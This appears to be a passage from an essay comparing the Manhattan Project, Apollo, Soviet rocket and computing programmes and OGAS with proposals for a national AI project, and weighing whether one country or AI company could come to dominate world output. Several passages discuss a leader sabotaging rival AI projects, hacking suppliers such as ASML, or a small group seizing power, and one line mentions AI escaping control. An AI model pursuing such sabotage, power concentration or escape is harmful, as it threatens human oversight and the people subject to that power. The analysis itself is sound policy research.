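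Korolev also needed large engines for his rocket, the N1. The country's leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, wanted toxic propellants that were easier to store, while Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. The two men already disliked each other, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev failed to reconcile them. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a designer of aircraft engines, who could offer only much smaller engines. As a result, the N1's first stage had 30 engines, compared with five on the Saturn V.

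Korolev died in January 1966. To save time and money, his successor's team never fired the complete first stage on the ground before a launch. All four N1 flights, between 1969 and 1972, failed while that stage was still burning. The second destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. In 1974 Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau and halted the project.

Groves had also paid for competing designs, so duplication alone cannot explain the Soviet failure. He could make the three uranium plants work together, whereas nobody in Moscow made Korolev and Glushko do so. But the Soviet programme also started late and had less money than Apollo, and better coordination might not have made up for that.

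### Soviet computers

Soviet computing began well. Sergei Lebedev had a small electronic computer running in Kiev by the end of 1950, and his next machine, the BESM, was one of the fastest in Europe. But the government ministry developing a competitor, the Strela, controlled the supply of the memory tubes that both machines needed. Lebedev worked for the Academy of Sciences, so he had to start with slower memory. The BESM reached its full speed only after he got the tubes.

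By the 1960s Soviet ministries and institutes were making computers that could not run each other's programs. The government ordered a single compatible family in 1967, and within two years it decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, which dated from 1964. Lebedev objected that a country that copied would always be behind. Supporters replied that the new machines could run the many programs already written for IBM's. The first of the new machines appeared in 1972, two years after IBM announced the System/360's successor.

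Lebedev's warning came true, but copying may not have been the main cause. Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives, which original designs would also have needed. Copying did at least give the Soviet Union and its allies a common standard, which they had lacked through two decades of building their own machines.

### A network for the whole economy

Some Soviet scientists hoped computers could solve the information problem that Hayek thought no planner could overcome. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and computer specialist, proposed that the armed forces build a network and share it with civilian planners. He also criticised how the Defence Ministry used its computers. The ministry rejected his proposal, and Kitov lost his job and his party membership.

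Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. His plan later became known as OGAS, from the Russian for a national automated system for managing the economy. Up to 20,000 computer centres at factories and offices would send data to 100 to 200 regional centres, which would connect to a main centre in Moscow. Glushkov estimated that the system would cost 20 billion roubles over 15 years and bring in five times as much. He warned that it would be harder to organise than the space and atomic programmes combined.

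American officials took the prospect seriously. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts in *InterNyet* (2008) that the CIA set up a group to study Soviet cybernetics, the science of control and communication. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that its commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage" by 1970. In his memo, he imagined whole industries controlled by computers that could teach themselves.

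Glushkov's main opponents were in his own government. The Central Statistical Administration collected the country's economic data, the State Planning Committee set targets, and the Finance Ministry controlled money. A national network could have given one of them power over the rest. Economists who wanted to give factory managers more freedom offered an alternative that, Glushkov later recalled, would cost no more than the paper for the decrees. The government tried a version of their reforms in 1965.

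OGAS finally reached the Politburo, the country's highest political body, on 1 October 1970. The media scholar Benjamin Peters describes the meeting in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, the two most powerful men in the country, were absent, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against the plan. By Glushkov's account, Garbuzov praised a poultry farm where a computer switched on lights and music to make the hens lay more eggs, and suggested that the country start with such simple uses. The Politburo left each ministry to build its own systems, few of which could exchange data. Glushkov was still campaigning for a national network when he died in 1982.

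### Too much central control or too little

These failures may be evidence against central control. The leadership in Moscow decided that the whole industry would copy IBM, so a mistake in that decision affected all of it. OGAS would also have depended on reports from factory managers, who exaggerated because their bonuses depended on meeting targets, and a faster network would have delivered those exaggerations to Moscow sooner.

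Peters and Gerovitch think the immediate obstacle was a lack of control over the ministries. Peters argues that Soviet officials competed for power and resources like rival companies, while the Americans who built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, cooperated with the help of government money. Gerovitch adds that ministries were happy to use computers when this strengthened their own position, but resisted a system that would have let outsiders see and direct their work.

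The comparison with ARPANET is a little unfair to Glushkov, because ARPANET connected four research sites in 1969 and never had to manage an economy. A more useful comparison is with Soviet military projects, which show that the state could coordinate difficult technical work when its leaders cared enough. The armed forces linked computers and radar stations into an experimental missile defence system that shot down a ballistic missile in March 1961. Stalin had earlier put the atomic bomb project under his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, who could take people and materials from any ministry.

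But it could do so only for a few projects at a time. A crash programme gets ahead partly by taking resources from other projects. The Manhattan Project used a special priority rating to get scarce materials before other wartime users, which would have been useless if everyone had one. OGAS could not gain priority in the same way, because it was meant to reorganise the ministries that were competing for resources.

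Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. Glushkov's network failed because nobody could force the ministries to accept it, and it might have worked badly even with their cooperation. An organisation that can run one project costing 0.4% of national output may still be unable to run half the economy. Crash programmes show that a single leadership can sometimes gain a technical lead, but not that it can manage whatever that lead brings under its control.

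### What the successful programmes had in common

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a target that everyone could recognise, plenty of money, a short deadline and a single customer. A research paper quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* stresses that neither depended on many people and companies adopting its technology. The Congressional Research Service compares them with federal energy research, which cost almost as much as both programmes together but pursued several goals over 35 years.

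| Programme | Target | Money | Deadline | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A working bomb | Almost unlimited | Before Germany | US government |
| Apollo | A man on the Moon and back | Ample until the late 1960s | End of 1969 | US government |
| Soviet Moon landing | A cosmonaut on the Moon and back | Scarce | 1967–68 | Soviet government |
| OGAS | A better-run economy | Never fully approved | About 15 years | Every ministry and factory |
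| US energy research | Clean, cheap and reliable energy | $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 prices | None | Private companies and households |
| AI development | More capable and useful models | Very large, but investors want a return | Staying ahead of rivals | Companies, governments and the public |

These conditions help, but they don't guarantee success. The Soviet Moon landing programme and the American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber both had a clear target, a deadline and a single customer, and both failed. Kennedy cancelled the bomber in 1961 after 15 years and about $1 billion. People who call for a new Manhattan Project rarely mention it. A fair test of whether these conditions work would count all the crash programmes, including the forgotten ones.

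AI development has the money and much of the urgency, but its target is less clear because researchers disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. A project could choose a narrower target, such as a model that can do all the work of an AI researcher, so that its staff would at least know when they had finished.

The biggest difference is that AI companies have customers. Serving them uses chips that a company could otherwise use for research, but customers also pay for new chips and show where the models fail. A government project could ignore customers if it wanted AI for one purpose, such as breaking into a rival's military computers, but it would need customers in almost every industry to produce most of the world's output. The Manhattan Project is therefore a better model for gaining an advantage over rivals than for taking over the world economy.

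### Proposals for a national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that officials in Washington would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed such a project, and that the government would have one by 2027 or 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts many of his assumptions about how fast AI will improve, but argues that a government takeover need not follow.

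These writers use different parts of the analogy. The commission's recommendation relies on the race with a rival. The Manhattan Project's race was partly imaginary, since Germany had investigated a bomb but never made a full-scale attempt to build one. American leaders did not know that, and a government racing China in AI could also overestimate its rival.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) relies more on secrecy. It argues that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, so the government should become more involved in protecting them. The laboratories may well need better security. But the Manhattan Project guarded its towns and censored letters, and Soviet spies still got in, while the secrecy made the work harder to coordinate.

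CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* emphasises land, guards and logistics. The Army built secret towns for the scientists in the 1940s, and the think tank thinks it could provide similar support for AI. This is one of the more practical uses of the analogy, because AI projects need large sites with a lot of electricity. But Groves could build the factories for his bomb material in the United States, while the most advanced AI chips come mainly from Taiwan.

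In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an article for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculate what a government AI project could buy if it combined private companies' computing power and spent a similar share of national output to the earlier programmes. At 2025 output, the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.4% would be about $122 billion a year, and NASA's peak of 0.8% about $244 billion.

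At the higher figure, three years of spending would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho also estimated the size of a run from projected sales of Nvidia's chips in the United States. They assumed that one project could use nearly all of them, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. They settled on 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and thought such a run would be possible by the end of 2027. On earlier trends, the industry would have taken until about 2030 to reach that scale.

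The two methods agree because private companies were already on course to spend as much on AI hardware as a national project would if it received the same share of economic output as NASA did at its peak. A national project would therefore get much of its advantage from combining the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

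The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find that much by giving the project priority access to new gas-fired power stations. Yet in November 2026 the largest AI site could draw about one gigawatt, and the largest planned site on Epoch AI's list is due to reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. A government that had started in 2025 might have done better, but the end of 2027 now looks too early for a single site to draw 7.4 gigawatts.

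Training would be difficult even with enough power. The proposed run is ten times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected clusters of H100s to start wasting much of their capacity, though newer networks have raised that limit. Berg and Ho warn that laboratories need time for smaller test runs before a big one. They do not account for the extra demand raising chip prices, or for a war over Taiwan that might cut off the supply.

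More computing would not bring a proportionate gain in ability either. The run would use at least 2,000 times as many operations as most of the Claude models released in 2026, whose progress came largely from better algorithms. A national project could combine the laboratories' methods as well as their chips, and the methods might matter more. But it would lose the benefit of competing laboratories trying different approaches, unless its leaders kept several teams doing so, as Groves did.

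### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. The Department of Energy leads it, and the government compares its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. According to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), the mission aims to connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

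Its organisation is very different from the Manhattan Project's. The department published 26 separate challenges in February 2026 and chose the first 278 projects in July, from more than 5,000 applications. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), in *美国启动创世纪计划*, reports that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Altogether 342 institutions are taking part. The total had reached 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI, following an order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).)

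The Genesis Mission's funding is also on a much smaller scale. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reports that several agencies are contributing to the federal share. The Department of Energy (2026) says outside partners have promised more than $800 million in addition. Even if the government spent all $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of the annual spending Berg and Ho calculate for a programme as large as the Manhattan Project at its peak.

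Genesis also lacks the freedom from budget politics that Groves enjoyed. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the mission's head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to it. A report by the American Institute of Physics quotes Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress who supports the mission but warned that cuts elsewhere in the department would harm it. Genesis has a ten-year deadline and a goal that is hard to measure, so it resembles the energy research of the 1970s more than the race for the bomb.

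In October 2026 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reports that it has four members, led by Jay Clayton. Groves owned the plants and could order them to work together, but neither Genesis nor the new force has taken control of the chips or models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which still compete with one another.

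## Whether faster growth could give one project most of world output

An inefficient organisation can still come to produce most of the world's output if it grows faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose a company produces 0.2% of world output, roughly Amazon's share, and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. After 27 years it would produce half of world output. If rising internal costs cut its growth to 15% a year, reaching that share would take 56 years.

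Companies of that size don't normally keep growing at 30% a year for decades. But Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay by Tom Davidson, argues that advanced AI could make an economy grow faster as it gets larger. A country with a big enough lead could then dominate world output without conquering anyone. An appendix discusses whether a single company could do the same.

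### Growth that depends on size

Two economies that both grow 3% a year keep the same relative size. Davidson expects AI to change this because an economy could turn its output directly into more workers (AI models and robots), which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

A simple formula shows what would follow if he is right. Let an economy of size Y grow at the rate

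g = k × Y^p

where k is a constant and p measures how much size helps. Start with two economies of 60 and 40. If p is 0, they grow equally fast. If p is 0.5, the larger grows 1.22 times as fast, because (60/40)^0.5 = 1.22. If p is −0.5, the smaller one has that advantage. The table shows the larger economy's share of the total, assuming that it starts out growing 3% a year.

| Years | p = −0.5 | p = 0 | p = 0.5 |
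|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 58% | 60% | 64% |
| 40 | 56% | 60% | 71% |
| 60 | 55% | 60% | 91% |

If p is 0.5, the leader gains little for decades and then pulls away quickly. By year 60, the leader is growing 30% a year and the follower 9%. After 67 years the formula gives the leader infinite output, so growth would have to slow before then.

Diseconomies of scale lower p, the power of size to which a project's growth rate is proportional. If p would be 0.5 but coordination costs reduce it by 0.2, the net power is 0.3, and the leader needs 96 years to reach a 90% share, compared with 59 without those costs. Internal costs would have to cancel the whole 0.5 to stop the leader from gaining share. Waste that doesn't rise with size is even less of an obstacle. With a 60-to-40 lead and p = 0.5, the leader could lose 18% of its growth to such waste and still keep its share.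 Once it was nine times as large as the follower, it could lose two-thirds.

Nobody has measured p for an AI project. For the world as a whole, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that each doubling of output multiplied absolute growth by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which makes p about 0.5 to 0.75. Davidson's graphs set p to 1, so they show a leader pulling away faster than this history suggests.

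The historical pattern also broke down. Extrapolating from growth between 1300 and 1950 would have predicted infinite output in the late twentieth century. Davidson's earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), explains that extra output used to support more people, who had more ideas, until richer families began having fewer children. AI workers could restore that feedback loop. But the pattern describes the world as a whole, and doesn't show that large countries grew faster than small ones. China, for example, had a third of world output in 1820 and then fell behind.

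### Britain's rise and America's share

Davidson also measures a lead in years. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow 3% a year along the same path, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces over 99% of their combined output.

Trade makes this harder because countries that trade freely grow together, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow a leader with a quarter of world output. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half. He thinks the United States could reach that share because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution (the essay's footnotes give 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900). He applies the factor of eight to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which turns 1:3 into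 8:3, or 73% of world output. For China, 1:4 becomes 8:4, or two-thirds.

The arithmetic is right, but 1500 to 1900 is much longer than the industrial revolution. By Maddison's estimates, Britain had about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose only about 3.3-fold. His figures also use purchasing power parity, under which the United States has 15% of world output today instead of 25%.

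| Starting share | After an eightfold rise | After a 3.3-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| United States at market exchange rates, 25% | 73% | 52% |
| United States at purchasing power parity, 15% | 59% | 37% |
| China, 20% | 67% | 45% |

Britain is a doubtful model. A country with 1% of world output can sell to a market a hundred times its size, which makes an eightfold rise easier than it would be for a country that already produces a large share of world output. Britain also lost its advantage. According to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain*, American industrial workers were 50% more productive than British ones by 1870 and twice as productive by 1914.

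An alliance has a better chance of passing the threshold. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

### Resources in space

A leader could also claim resources that nobody uses yet. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. (Based on the Earth's size and distance from the sun, the share is about one part in 2.2 billion.) He suggests that capturing all of the sun's energy could raise output by a factor of a billion, if raw materials did not run short.

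Gaining resources in space would not necessarily raise the leader's share. If a country with 60% of world output took 60% of the new resources, it would still have 60%. To increase its share, it would need some advantage from arriving first, and Davidson leaves open whether there is one. But space could make a temporary lead permanent. A lead based on better technology would end once others had copied everything there was to invent, but a country that owned most of the solar system would stay ahead even then.

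### Copying by followers

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that technology spreads. Followers can take a new robot apart or learn from what a laboratory publishes. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and that graph alone made similar models easier to build.

In the example with p at 0.5, copying has to add only about half a percentage point to the follower's growth at the start for the follower to keep its 40% share. If the follower did nothing until year 60, it would need 21 points to stop its share from falling further. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) also found that followers did much better if they acted early, based on thousands of simulations of two rival economies. The gap closed by itself in some simulations, but in others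 a small lead grew into extreme dominance. This sometimes happened without any AI that improved itself, because the leader reinvested its earnings in hardware or learned from wider use of its systems. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and never escapes control.

A leading country would find it hard to stop the copying. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by, for example, directing German workers to build robots in German factories. The robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax their output. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep much of the profit. The US government could ban such deals, but that would make the United States poorer in the short run, and Chinese companies might take the business instead.

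Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only if it were unusually well coordinated internally. He can imagine this if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their limits on chip exports to keep advanced AI from authoritarian states. Otherwise, the conflicting interests of the country's companies would help its rivals.

Any such coalition would also set a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

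Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, argues in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that if AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, copying its products and learning from its former staff would both be too slow to matter. Davidson replies that followers would have AI too, perhaps only six months behind the leader's. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead could be enough. In *AI 2027*, a project that far behind the leader does research about 100 times more slowly.

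Davidson partly concedes this, and estimates that such a lead could be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expects rapid software improvement to end eventually, after which followers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories took many more years to spread, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software improvement to overlap with the spread of robots and factories, so the leader would already control most of the useful factories.

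### Suppliers, governments and armies

A leader would also need equipment that only a few companies can make. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Davidson argues that ASML could demand a large share of the gains, because it could wait six months and sell to the second-best AI project instead. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could buy ASML, hack it, or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, since ASML keeps its secrets on computers without internet connections and in its engineers' heads. He thinks rebuilding ASML's factories would take months even with much better AI. ASML would have far less bargaining power if the leader could sabotage every other project, because ASML would then have no other buyer.

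A country could produce most of the world's output and still be unable to impose its will on rivals with nuclear weapons. In an exchange that Davidson posted, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepts that he should have discussed this. He replies that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons, and that a country that controlled space would control most of the future anyway.

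A company's first obstacle would be its own government, which Davidson thinks would have strong security reasons to intervene before the company gained so much industrial power. But governments might help the company instead. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an "AI black hole", in which competing states exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up industries such as energy and logistics, and governments absorb the companies into the security state. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility that depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the best models.

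### Could one company do it?

Davidson's appendix begins with a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps because it automated research first and then bought most of the world's chips. The company would control nearly all the world's thinking power but would still need factories, machines and robots. He estimates the world's productive capital at $400 trillion, four times the annual world output of $100 trillion.

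Suppose a company has $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a rival catches up. If its robots and factories can build copies of themselves in a month, it will have $1 trillion × 2^9, or $512 trillion, by then. That is more than everyone else's capital combined, which would be about $472 trillion if world capital is four times the current world output of $118 trillion.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson had estimated that capital would take about a year to double after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. For comparison, computing capacity at the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months, using parts from suppliers around the world.

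The discussion in the comments made Davidson think the scenario more plausible, though he would still bet against it. His reason was that by the time software stopped improving quickly, the company would have much better AI to design its robots. He now thinks that in the most likely version, the company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital, which doubles in about a month at first and then faster. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would end with $16 trillion, or 4% of the world's present capital. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the company would pass $400 trillion, the world's present total, in about four months.

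A company does have one advantage over a country, because it can more easily refuse deals that would help its rivals, while a government would have to forbid thousands of firms to make them. In his argument, internal costs therefore affect both how fast the leader grows and whether it can keep its technology to itself.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Some legal scholars, including Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, worry that the AI industry could produce a monopoly even without sabotage or special favours. A *natural monopoly* exists when one firm can serve a whole market more cheaply than two, as when a second railway would duplicate the track of the first. AI has similar economics, because training a model is expensive but using it to answer one more question is cheap. The owner of a popular model also collects more data from users, which could help it improve the model and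 attract still more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They give rough figures of $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it for its users, against more than $10 billion in revenue. If two firms each trained a model and split those users, they would spend $7 billion in total instead of $6 billion. One firm is still cheaper, so the market meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but a rival with a slightly better product could easily overcome that difference.

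Followers also pay much less than leaders. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months, which would cut it to an eighth in two years. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, not counting its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less than it did because models now improve mainly by practising on problems that engineers design. Customers may also keep paying for several models that are good at different things. Google had the Transformer, plenty of money and huge data centres in 2017, yet OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it.

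This is good evidence about the market so far. But it depends on a six-month-old model being a reasonable substitute for the best one, which would no longer be true if progress became as fast as Kokotajlo expects. Goldstein and Salib also don't analyze the markets for chips and cloud computing, where a leader might keep followers out by buying up the computing they need.

In one scenario, world output grows 10% a year, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion over the 19 years to 2045. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion, but competition keeps their profit margins at about 1%. Each company's revenue equals 1.5% of world output, about two and a half times Amazon's share today. AI has transformed the economy in this scenario, but no single company is close to controlling it.

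### How large the laboratories are now

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That was about 12 times as much as a year earlier and, according to Kitson's *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (2026), more than in the first half of the year. At that rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, or 0.05% of the $128 trillion that the IMF forecasts for world output in 2026. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $25 billion a year in March. Even if that has since doubled, the two companies' combined annual revenue equals less than 0.1% of world output, and their value added is even smaller.

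Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% over the previous quarter. Growth had been about 144% the quarter before. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would equal half of today's world output in about four and a half years. If the growth rate instead kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, revenue would level off at around $84 billion a year. Two quarters of data cannot show which projection is closer to the truth.

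Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the current rate. That is close to the $1 trillion in Davidson's first scenario, but the money will go largely to companies that own chips and data centres, not into factories that can copy themselves. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. For now, its suppliers have enough bargaining power to take much of what it earns.
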